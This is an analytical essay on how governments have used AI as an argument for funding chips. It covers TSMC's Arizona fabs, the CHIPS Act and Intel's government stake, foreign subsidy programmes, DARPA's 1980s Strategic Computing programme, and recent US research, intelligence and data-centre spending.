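TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production on the 4 nanometre process at the end of 2024. It had planned to start earlier that year, but could not find enough workers with experience of installing chipmaking equipment. TSMC says the fab's yield matches that of its fabs in Taiwan. Goldberg (2024) called the plant's progress a challenge to sceptics, who had expected the advantages of experience to keep production in Asia. TSMC brought its experience from Taiwan by sending engineers and starting with a process it had used there for years.

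Chips cost more to make in America. TSMC said in 2023 that constructing fab buildings there cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan, but machines account for most of a fab's cost and are priced similarly everywhere. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. A 20% increase would add only about $180 to the price of a B200. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost NT$14.3 billion (about $440 million) in 2024 but made a profit of NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

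By outside estimates, the first fab's full capacity is 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's total. But AI accelerators don't need many wafers. At a 60% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide dies for more than four million B200s a year if the fab made nothing else, but Apple, AMD and others also use it.

The larger gap is in packaging, the step after the wafers are finished. The Arizona fab has depended on Taiwan for advanced packaging, so a blockade would stop its AI chips from becoming finished accelerators. The United States has paid much of the cost of a secure supply of AI chips, but the supply will not be fully secure until more packaging plants open at home. Amkor is building one near the fab with CHIPS Act money, but has moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028. SK Hynix has broken ground on a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), also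 planned for 2028.

### Intel's delays and the government's stake

Several other subsidised projects are running late. The table gives dates from the Congressional Research Service.

| Project | Production planned for | Revised date | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2027 | Uncertain federal funding, then strong AI demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |
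| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too few customers |

TSMC had delayed its second fab to 2028, but sped it up because of AI orders. Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022, as part of what The Dispatch calls a "rather blatant push" to get the CHIPS Act passed. In July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers, though construction was continuing in June 2026. Subsidies can lower the cost of building a fab, but they don't create demand for its chips. Intel has done better in Arizona, where it makes its 18A chips in a new fab that the CHIPS Act helped to fund.

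In August 2025 the US government turned Intel's grants into a 9.9% shareholding. Intel was to receive the remaining $5.7 billion of its factory award as soon as possible, plus $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. The government had already paid it $2.2 billion, so its total contribution was $11.1 billion. The government received about 433 million shares, then worth roughly $10.7 billion.

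Taxpayers therefore got something valuable in return for money that would otherwise have been a grant. But the deal also freed Intel from the milestones in its factory award, so the government could no longer withhold money if Intel didn't build. It was left mainly with an investor's interest in Intel's share price, which may conflict with the original aim of building factories, since cancelling an unprofitable fab can be good for shareholders.

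Another term discourages Intel from selling its factories. If Intel's share of its own manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Critics worry about favouritism, because the government now profits when Intel does well and also sets tariffs and export rules for Intel's competitors. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it, so the Intel deal has not become a general rule.

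ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) repeats an industry projection that the United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. The projection dates from 2024, before Intel delayed its Ohio project and before TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. TSMC says about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona. A share near 28% looks possible, but it depends mostly on TSMC finishing fabs that it has only recently started or hasn't started yet.

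### Jobs

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates how many jobs the Act has created. It uses quarterly employment figures for each industry in each American county to compare changes in employment over time. It first compares counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries. It then compares counties with fabs, which were due to get most of the money, with counties that had other kinds of chip facility.

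The first comparison shows a gain of 110 chip industry jobs per county and the second a gain of 180. Either way, the national total is about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs. Erten and colleagues roughly estimate a further 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related sectors such as construction, down from the 28,000 to 35,000 they estimated in January 2026, before the final version in June. They found mixed evidence on whether total employment or output rose in the affected counties, so some of the new workers may have left other local jobs.

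Hiring began to rise in mid-2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired in anticipation of the law. But the world was also short of chips in 2021, which would have led chipmakers to hire more even without a bill. The second comparison only partly corrects for this, because fabs probably gained more from the shortage than design offices did.

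If the estimates are right, the $30.7 billion of grants comes to about $2 million per direct job, before counting the tax credit. That is very expensive for a jobs programme, although many of the fabs haven't opened yet and will hire more people when they do. Verhoogen acknowledges in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that jobs probably weren't the main purpose and that security mattered more.

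### Programmes in other countries

The sums in this table aren't directly comparable, because some include loans or private money and the tax credits have no fixed budget.

| | Main support | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tax credits of 25% for research and 5% for equipment, and a ten-year programme of NT$300 billion (about $9 billion) | Keep the leading edge at home | TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan |
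| South Korea | 20% tax credit for large chipmakers, and a 33 trillion won ($23 billion) package with many loans | Keep its lead in memory and build a large cluster near Seoul | SK Hynix and Samsung have over 80% of the HBM market |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | Secure supply and return to the leading edge | TSMC fab open in Kumamoto, trial 2 nanometre transistors at Rapidus |
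| EU | An estimated €86 billion by 2030, public and private | 20% of the world market by 2030 | Official forecast of 11.7% by 2030 |
| India | ₹760 billion ($10 billion) | Start a chip industry | Mostly packaging plants so far |

Taiwan and South Korea have the best results, but their current programmes explain little of that success. SK Hynix was developing HBM a decade before South Korea raised its tax credit to 20%. Both countries built on industries that their governments had helped to start long before, and Goldberg stresses that those industries also depended on foreign knowledge.

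Japan is subsidising both TSMC and a new company, Rapidus. It offered TSMC up to ¥476 billion for a fab in Kumamoto that makes older types of chip. The fab opened in 2024, and TSMC is now building a leading-edge fab next to it. Rapidus, founded in 2022, has a much harder task. It has never mass-produced a chip, but it aims to mass-produce 2 nanometre chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, while its first private shareholders had put in only ¥7.3 billion. Rapidus has shown that it can make working transistors, but it still has to reach a competitive yield and win customers from TSMC, which began volume production of 2 nanometre chips in 2025 and has been learning from it since.

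The EU has struggled partly because it controls little of the money. Its auditors found in 2025 that the European Commission was responsible for only €4.5 billion, about 5% of the estimated €86 billion, with the rest expected from national governments and companies. They thought the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20% target. Germany had offered Intel about €10 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in July 2025, for much the same reason that it delayed its Ohio project. TSMC and three European companies are building a fab in Dresden with €5 billion of public money. It will mostly serve carmakers and other industrial customers, so it will do little for Europe's supply of AI chips.

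India's central government pays half the cost of approved projects, and state governments often add more. Few companies would build a fab there without this help, so the subsidies are probably not going to projects that would have happened anyway. The greater risk is that the fabs never become competitive. Tata, an Indian conglomerate, is building the first large one. It is licensing its process from a Taiwanese foundry and will make 28-nanometre and older chips, several generations behind those that AI developers use.

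## AI as the argument for chip funding in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, long before AI companies bought enough chips to matter to chipmakers, governments cited AI as a reason to fund chip research. The main American example was Strategic Computing, a programme on which the defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it set out to develop the chips and computers for them at the same time. Roland and Shiman (2002) based their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing*, on interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its funding before they had finished.

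### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and work began in 1982. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with tens of thousands of transistors. The fifth would reason from stored facts and rules, using many processors in parallel, and people would be able to talk to it in ordinary language. The Japanese government spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) on the project.

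The announcement caused alarm abroad because Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a 1983 book that Japan was about to do the same in AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress and suggested DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond. He had a stake in that response, since DARPA had funded his research for years and two companies he had co-founded later won Strategic Computing contracts.

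Governments and companies elsewhere used the Japanese project to justify several programmes of their own. American computer and chip companies set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and put $300 million into it over eight years. Britain started the Alvey Programme, and DARPA asked Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

### Kahn's proposal and Cooper's demands

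Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, wanted more money for computer research before he heard of the Japanese project. He thought microelectronics, computers with many processors, and AI were ready for rapid progress. His new boss, Robert Cooper, had run a NASA space centre and wanted research that industry and the armed forces would use.

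In a September 1982 draft, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Roland and Shiman point out that AI was only one of the draft's three goals, though they say it is easy to read as an AI manifesto. Kahn did not yet present the three fields as depending on each other, and he left most military uses to a later programme.

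Cooper tried out the idea on members of Congress. They liked it but told him that a request of this size needed a clear payoff. Kahn objected that nobody could say in advance what basic research would produce. He liked to compare such research to the Lewis and Clark expedition across the American West, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had already known what they would find.

Kahn made some concessions in his May 1983 draft. He now proposed a first phase costing $689 million, including $130.5 million (19%) for three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a system to help commanders manage battles, and a self-steering underwater vehicle. The draft also replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival.

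Cooper still wasn't satisfied. Later that year, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan. The final version, of October 1983, replaced the underwater vehicle with one that drove on land. It also derived the research's technical targets from the applications, which the plan had previously treated as a possible result of the research.

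### How the plan connected robots to chips

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. In the final plan, the bottom layer was infrastructure, meaning shared services such as networks and chip production for researchers. The next layers up were microelectronics, computer architecture, and then AI, which included vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that apply many if-then rules taken from human specialists). The three military applications were at the top. Kahn expected better chips to make better computers possible, which would in turn make better AI possible. Cooper read the pyramid from the top down, with each application determining what AI it needed, the AI determining the computers, and the computers determining the chips.

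DARPA's planned land vehicle shows how an AI goal became an argument for chip funding. The vehicle was meant to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. Planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. Its vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, 250 to 3,300 times the 30 million to 40 million that computers of the time could run. The computer also had to weigh no more than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt, so engineers couldn't simply connect hundreds of existing machines and would need much denser and more efficient chips.

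The argument had two weaknesses. The vehicle's designers needed new chips and computers by a fixed date, but researchers couldn't promise breakthroughs on schedule. And nobody knew whether a machine with that much computing power could drive cross-country. The planners had estimated how much their existing AI methods would need, and if those methods were wrong, faster chips would not be enough.

### Selling it to Congress

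Congress was more worried about Japan than DARPA was. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million DARPA wanted for the first year.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. Cooper used the threat anyway, and later said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument and had used it "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

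Robert Everett, who had worked on early air-defence computers, and Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, sat on a Defense Science Board panel that reviewed the military applications. Both thought AI was less ready than DARPA claimed. Brooks recommended concentrating on powerful small computers, which commercial demand was already improving. The panel reported in December 1984, too late to affect the decision.

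### Where the money went

In the 1984 financial year, the first full year of funding, DARPA spent $49.1 million on the programme. The dollar amounts in the table are calculated from Roland and Shiman's percentages.

| Category | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | 29.8% | $14.6 million |
| Infrastructure | 23.4% | $11.5 million |
| Computer architecture | 19.1% | $9.4 million |
| Military applications | 14.7% | $7.2 million |
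| AI | 13.0% | $6.4 million |

AI received the least funding. The chip and infrastructure projects were ready to start, while AI and the applications needed more planning first, so AI's small share doesn't necessarily mean that it was included only to win support for the other projects.

Most of the microelectronics money went to pilot production lines for gallium arsenide chips. Gallium arsenide can switch faster than silicon and withstands radiation better, including the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but it is more expensive and harder to work with. Kahn's May 1983 draft called for one or more lines, each making 100 wafers a week.

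The military valued gallium arsenide mainly for equipment in space. When Reagan started his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Cooper thought it would fail and feared that it would take money from DARPA's other work. He moved DARPA's missile defence research to the new programme's own office, and the gallium arsenide work went with it. By the end of the 1986 financial year, microelectronics accounted for only 4% of Strategic Computing's spending. Losing the gallium arsenide work probably did little harm to AI, because ordinary silicon kept improving and today's AI accelerators use it.

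The 4% understates the programme's spending on chips, because DARPA paid for its most important chip project, MOSIS, as infrastructure.

### Sharing wafers through MOSIS

In the 1970s, a university researcher with an idea for a chip had almost no way to get it made, because large companies owned the factories and a single wafer could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In January 1981, DARPA set up MOSIS at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which solved this problem by putting many people's designs on the same wafer.

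Designers sent their files to the institute over the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network. Staff checked that each file followed the design rules, grouped designs that needed the same process, and translated them into the form a commercial foundry required. One company made the masks and another made the wafers. The institute then tested the wafers, had them cut up, and sent the packaged chips back to the designers. A run of 10 to 20 wafers cost $50,000 to $60,000, but sharing it made the cost manageable. If 50 designers split a $55,000 run equally, each would pay $1,100.

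The service depended on Carver Mead and Conway's simplified design rules, which expressed every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ. For example, neighbouring metal strips had to be at least 3λ apart, which is 6 micrometres if λ is 2 micrometres and 3 micrometres if λ is 1. A design could therefore be sent to different foundries, or later to a finer process, unlike today's leading-edge designs.

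MOSIS also had to allow for defects. If 40% of the chips of some design were likely to be faulty, staff put three copies on the wafer. The chance that at least one would work was then

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

Costs and waiting times changed little as the chips improved.

| | 1984 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 4 micrometres | 2 micrometres |
| Price of a chip | $233 | $258 |
| Time from design file to delivery | 9.9 weeks | 8.1 weeks |

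These prices are for simple chips on scheduled runs. The average project in 1987 cost more, $3,635, because some researchers wanted finer features or couldn't wait for the next run. MOSIS could sometimes deliver in three weeks, but it usually waited until it had enough designs to fill a wafer. It handled 258 projects in 1981 and 1,880 in 1989. In one 12-month period in 1987 and 1988, DARPA spent $9 million on MOSIS, about three-quarters of it on making the chips.

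David Patterson's group at Berkeley used MOSIS to develop processors with a small set of simple instructions, an approach called RISC. John Hennessy's group at Stanford did similar work. Sun Microsystems based its SPARC computers on the Berkeley designs. The British company Acorn drew on Berkeley's published work for its first ARM processor, the ancestor of the processors in nearly all smartphones.

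DARPA's own account, *Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI)*, lists RISC processors among the results of its chip research. Seymour Cray and IBM had worked on the idea earlier, so DARPA helped develop RISC more than it created it, though the claim is fair if it means the versions that came into wide use.

MOSIS began two years before Strategic Computing, so it did not need AI to get started, but the AI programme gave it more money and some political protection. George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director who had moved to Texas Instruments, saw MOSIS as subsidised competition. MOSIS was also an awkward fit for DARPA, which prefers risky research to routine services. In 1986 commercial customers placed only 1.5% of the orders, and a study that year concluded that a private company probably couldn't take it over. As a layer of the Strategic Computing pyramid, MOSIS had an official purpose that Congress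 had already approved.

### What lasted when AI funding fell

Strategic Computing did not produce the promised machine intelligence, though some of its AI was useful. A system for the US Pacific Fleet could reduce the time for a planning job from the staff's usual 15 hours to 90 minutes. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a program that recognised 1,000 spoken words with 95% accuracy, but it took ten times as long as the speech.

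That year Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that spending more on existing methods could not make up for this. The office's budget for AI and robotics, including work outside Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz also ended funding for the land vehicle.

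He moved what money he could into parallel computers, which were making faster progress. One was the Connection Machine, which the start-up Thinking Machines built with about 65,000 simple processors. Its designers had intended it for AI, but the second model, in 1987, was much better at scientific calculation. It could do 2 billion to 10 billion operations a second on large problems, close to the lower end of what DARPA had wanted for the vehicle's vision system. DARPA moved this work into a new programme for high-performance computing, which aimed to solve scientific problems rather than develop machine intelligence. Strategic Computing disappeared from the budget in 1993.

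Some of the hardware ideas returned to AI much later. Carnegie Mellon's Warp computer, which DARPA began funding before Strategic Computing, was a systolic array, in which simple processors pass numbers to their neighbours in a regular rhythm. This design is very good at multiplying matrices, and Google uses it in its TPUs. The computing power available in the 1980s was also far too low. A single H100 does about 10,000 times as many operations a second as DARPA's planners' highest estimate of what the vehicle's vision would need.

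Computers built specially for AI did worse. The programme bought more than 100 machines designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI research, when they sold for $50,000 to $100,000 each. By early 1986 researchers were choosing ordinary workstations instead, because they also ran LISP and cost a third or a quarter as much, even after DARPA's discounts. As Brooks had expected, the larger commercial market had improved general-purpose computers faster. Symbolics, the main supplier of LISP machines, went bankrupt in 1993.

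### Alvey and VHSIC

Britain's Alvey Programme ran for about five years from 1983. It was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, whose committee had proposed it in response to Japan's project. The government provided about £200 million and companies about £150 million. Like the American plan, it funded both chips and AI, along with software engineering and better ways for people to use computers. But Alvey had no equivalent of DARPA's military applications, and companies had to share the cost of their projects.

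Alvey got British companies and universities to work together, but it did not make the industry competitive with Japan's. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and an Alvey participant. The Fifth Generation project had disappointing results too. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but few customers wanted them, and ordinary machines were catching up in speed.

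The US Defense Department funded chips through its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme without promising AI. The programme began in 1979 because Harold Brown, the defence secretary, worried that American weapons did not contain the best chips American companies could make. An executive at Westinghouse, one of the contractors, said that no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. The Soviet Union was the rival, and the programme aimed to put chips with features of 1.25 micrometres, and later less than one, into military equipment.

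The department planned to spend $320.5 million on VHSIC over six years, or about $53 million a year, more than three times what Strategic Computing spent on microelectronics in its first full year. VHSIC's best-known result is VHDL, a circuit-description language that chip designers still use.

### Whether AI was a pretext

VHSIC shows that American officials didn't need AI to get money for chips. In 1981, a Defense Science Board study ranked VHSIC first and machine intelligence eighth among 17 technologies that could greatly improve American weapons. But VHSIC money went mainly to defence contractors. Kahn also wanted to support university research and computer design, and AI was a more useful argument for funding those.

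Kahn also believed in AI. Allen Newell, a leading AI researcher, described him as the field's agent in Washington. Budget cuts in 1986 reduced the programme's funding for computer architecture by more than a third, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, but reduced its AI funding by only 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. DARPA would probably have cut AI first if it had been only a sales pitch. Schwartz made his deeper cuts later, after several years of disappointing results.

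AI was one of several sincere goals. The Japanese threat was closer to a pretext, at least for Cooper, who used it without believing that Japan was ahead. The military applications were a real goal for Cooper, but Kahn accepted them mainly to get the money. Some researchers cared little which argument had worked. At a 1985 conference, one participant called the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money."

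## AI as the argument for chip funding since 2017

DARPA barely mentioned AI when it asked for new chip funding in 2017. By 2026 the Commerce Department was justifying research awards by their value to AI, and the White House wanted $9 billion so that spy agencies could run the latest models. A fair test of each programme is whether the spending would still make sense if demand for AI fell, and whether it relieves a real limit on AI.

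### DARPA and the end of Moore's law

DARPA announced its Electronics Resurgence Initiative in *Beyond Scaling* (2017). The Defense Department wanted $75 million for it in the 2018 budget, which would bring total funding, including DARPA's existing electronics research, to more than $200 million. DARPA argued that Moore's law was running out and that, if smaller transistors no longer brought enough progress, the United States would need other ways to make better chips to keep its lead.

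In 2017 DARPA proposed work on new materials, on chips specialised for one kind of task, and on software to make such chips cheaper to design. It mentioned machine learning once, as evidence of how much specialised hardware such as GPUs could achieve. In 1983, by contrast, it had presented AI as the goal that better chips would serve.

The trade association for American chipmakers welcomed DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI) within days (SIA, 2017). The initiative grew into a five-year programme worth more than $1.5 billion (DARPA, 2019). In its second phase, DARPA turned towards defence manufacturing and secure hardware (DARPA, 2018). The later ERI 2.0 aims to reinvent chip manufacturing in the United States (DARPA, *What is ERI?*).

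The initiative didn't depend on AI demand, since radars and radios also need specialised chips. Its benefit to AI was further off. DARPA wanted circuits that store and process data in the same place, which could ease the memory problem that limits AI chips, but the main AI accelerators still do the two in separate places.

### The AI commission's request

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, both large buyers of chips. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States could not lead in AI without leading in chips. It wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to have several domestic sources of leading-edge chips.

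Two generations take about five years at TSMC's recent pace. Whether the United States has met the goal depends on which factories count. Intel's 18A process in Arizona is more than two generations ahead of SMIC's best known process, but the 4 nanometre process at TSMC's Arizona fab is only about one generation ahead.

The commission asked for a 40% refundable tax credit for chip factories and about $12 billion for research. SIA's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) endorsed the report the same day and put the total at $35 billion, not counting the credit. It noted that the proposals largely echoed existing legislation. The *CHIPS for America Act* (June 2020) had already proposed a tax credit starting at 40% and about $12 billion for research, including $2 billion for DARPA's initiative. Congress authorised the grant and research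 programmes in January 2021 but didn't fund them.

The commission therefore added an AI argument to a plan that already had support in Congress and the industry. The chipmakers' endorsement is weak evidence for the plan, because they stood to receive the money and had given the commission their views during its work. A memo from Harvard's Belfer Center had also urged the commission to support leading-edge factories at home, partly because automated weapons would need chips the military could trust.

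The table compares the commission's requests with the law that Congress passed in 2022.

| | Commission, 2021 | CHIPS Act, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for factories | 40% | 25% |
| Grants and loans for factories | about $23 billion | $39 billion |
| Research | about $12 billion | about $13 billion |
| Target for the lead over China | Two generations | None |

The $23 billion is the commission's $35 billion request minus the part for research. The Act's research figure comes from SIA (2024) and includes $11 billion for the Commerce Department. Congress approved more grant money than the commission had requested, but a smaller tax credit. On a $20 billion fab, the commission's credit would have paid up to $8 billion, $3 billion more than the credit in the original Act. ITIF (2024) wanted Congress to extend the credit to companies that only design chips, such as Nvidia.

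### Cars, jobs, defence and Taiwan

The Senate passed the CHIPS Act 64 to 33 in July 2022, and the House passed it 243 to 187. A shortage of chips for cars had made the bill urgent. In January 2022 the Commerce Department reported that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. In March the Senate Commerce Committee heard from the heads of Intel, Micron, Lam Research and the truck maker PACCAR, but not from any AI developer.

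Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that losing Taiwan's chips would cause a deep recession and leave the United States unable to make military equipment. When President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, he talked about car prices, Javelin anti-tank missiles and construction jobs.

The law mentions AI mainly in its science half, which puts it first on a list of technologies for the National Science Foundation to focus on. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the priorities for factory awards, which don't name AI. Under them, Commerce is to fill gaps in domestic supply and secure chips for national security, manufacturing, critical infrastructure and technology leadership. AI could come under technology leadership, but so could many other things.

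How the money was divided doesn't settle whether Congress had AI in mind either. Congress reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion for older chips, the kind carmakers had lacked, and Commerce later gave most of the grants to leading-edge plants. Those plants can make AI chips, but they also reduce dependence on Taiwan. And Commerce made its awards after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are poor evidence of what Congress was thinking that July.

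The commission can't have originated the bill, because the main provisions came first. It may have won over some members or strengthened the case for leading-edge factories specifically. The vote can't show how much influence the commission had, because members voted once on a package that also covered science, and those worried about AI usually had other reasons to support the package. The bill would probably have passed without the AI argument, since so many supporters based their case on the chip shortage, jobs and Taiwan.

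If AI demand fell, the new fabs would have fewer orders, but they would still protect against the loss of Taiwan's chips. They only partly ease the limit that chip supply places on AI, because the chips they make still need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

AI became more prominent in the argument after the Act passed. SCSP, which Schmidt founded after the commission closed, credited chips and computing power with a decade of progress in AI in its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023). A year later, as the second Trump administration prepared to take office, the chipmakers' association listed AI among its reasons for the Act, after economic strength and national security.

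### The new research awards

The Trump administration kept most of the factory awards but cancelled most of the research programme. GAO, which audits spending for Congress, found that Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion available. The largest, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research centre. Commerce said the creation of Natcast had broken federal law.

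In September 2025 Commerce invited new proposals, especially in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It now takes shares in the companies it funds. The table lists the main awards and plans since then, using figures from GAO and three other sources. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) covers the final quantum awards, and *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (Evertiq, 2026) covers power chips. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* covers the AI computing plans.

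| Purpose | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Quantum computing | about $2 billion, of which $775 million was final by September 2026 |
| AI computing | $874 million |
| Using AI to find materials for chipmaking | $500 million |
| Power semiconductors | $389 million |
| Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | $250 million |
| A new light source for EUV lithography | $150 million |

AI computing accounts for only about a fifth of the $4.2 billion total, and quantum computing for nearly half. The $500 million award went to one company, SandboxAQ, which will use AI as a research tool. NIST (2026) justified the award by saying that AI can identify new chemistries for chipmaking and speed up development. If that works, it would help chipmakers regardless of AI demand, but a new material takes years to reach a production line.

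### The $874 million for AI computing

In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies:

| Company | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging that stacks and connects chips |
| Extropic | $75 million | Processors that use random heat fluctuations to calculate |
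| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulation for the wiring in chips and packages |
| OBSIDIA | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious parts |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Base material for optical components |

GlobalFoundries would work on co-packaged optics. Data centres send data between distant chips as light, but the electrical signal first has to travel from the processor to a separate module that converts it. Co-packaged optics puts the converter next to the processor, which saves energy and lets chips exchange more data. Nvidia had already announced network switches with this technology in 2025, using TSMC's manufacturing. The award therefore mainly supports developing the technology in the United States, and Commerce expects it to speed up that work by two to three years.

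Memory is a more serious limit on AI, but Kepler's award probably won't help with the current shortage. The company still has to develop its new memory, and someone then has to manufacture it in volume. IDC and SK Hynix expect the shortage to start easing between 2028 and 2030 anyway.

Chip packaging is also in short supply, and the Commerce Department has partly worked against its own aim of addressing this. In January 2025 it awarded $100 million each to three packaging research projects. It has since ended one award, and as of July 2026 it had not decided what to do with the other two. Even if Multibeam receives its full $140 million, that is less than half of the $300 million originally awarded.

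Most of this research could be useful even without an AI boom, since other large computers also need faster links and denser packaging. Extropic's processors are the riskiest part, because nobody has yet shown that they can compete with ordinary chips on large, practical problems. That risk can be reasonable in a research programme, but it is hard to justify as a remedy for today's shortages. The total of $874 million is about what TSMC spends on plant and equipment in five days.

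The letters also didn't commit Commerce to pay. TrendForce's *U.S. Plans to Invest US$874 Million* (2026) made this clear, while Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026) described the companies as already having the money. On 9 December Commerce signed a final research award with GlobalFoundries for up to $300 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026). The matching amount suggests this award is for the optics project.

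### Chips for the intelligence agencies

The White House has approved a secret request for $9 billion to get advanced chips for American intelligence agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May. The agencies mostly run classified models in Amazon data centres separate from its ordinary ones. They lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which need a lot of power and liquid cooling, so the CIA and the National Security Agency couldn't use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified work.

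If each accelerator costs about $50,000 with its server and networking, $9 billion would buy 180,000 accelerators, which would need about 360 megawatts. The actual number of accelerators would be lower because some of the money would go to secure buildings. The request is large even for these agencies, equal to 11% of the $81.9 billion that the administration wants for the National Intelligence Program in 2027. The $81.9 billion figure comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

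If commercial demand for AI fell, the agencies would still have intercepts to search, though they might regret not waiting for cheaper chips. The purchase would relieve a limit on their work but not on AI as a whole, because while chips are scarce, each accelerator the CIA gets is unavailable to other buyers.

In May, Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion, and the administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to start sooner. A June request for emergency defence money included $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). That sum may include some of the chip money, but its contents are secret. Other agencies are spending much less. The FBI, for example, plans to spend up to $88 million on servers and other AI hardware, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Plans $88M AI Infrastructure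 Investment* (2026).

Calling something a priority for AI doesn't always bring money. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) complains that the same June request had no dedicated funding for the AI software that the president had just told agencies to adopt. Lackey acknowledges in the article that Lackey's company sells such software.

### Federal help for data centres

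Private companies pay for most data centres. OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors were to fund the $500 billion Stargate project that President Trump presented at the White House in January 2025. The government has mainly helped with permits, land, tax and energy. In a July 2025 executive order, Trump sped up environmental reviews for large data centres and told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites where private developers could build. That November it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

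A 2025 tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the first year instead of over about six years. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the earlier deduction on $10 billion of servers is worth about $170 million, or less than 2% of the price. The rule covers most industries, so Congress can't have passed it only for AI.

The reactor loan does fairly well on both parts of the test. Other customers could use the electricity if AI demand fell, and power is likely to become a tighter limit around 2029 or 2030. The tax deduction does worse because, while chips are scarce, it mostly helps companies bid against each other for the same servers.

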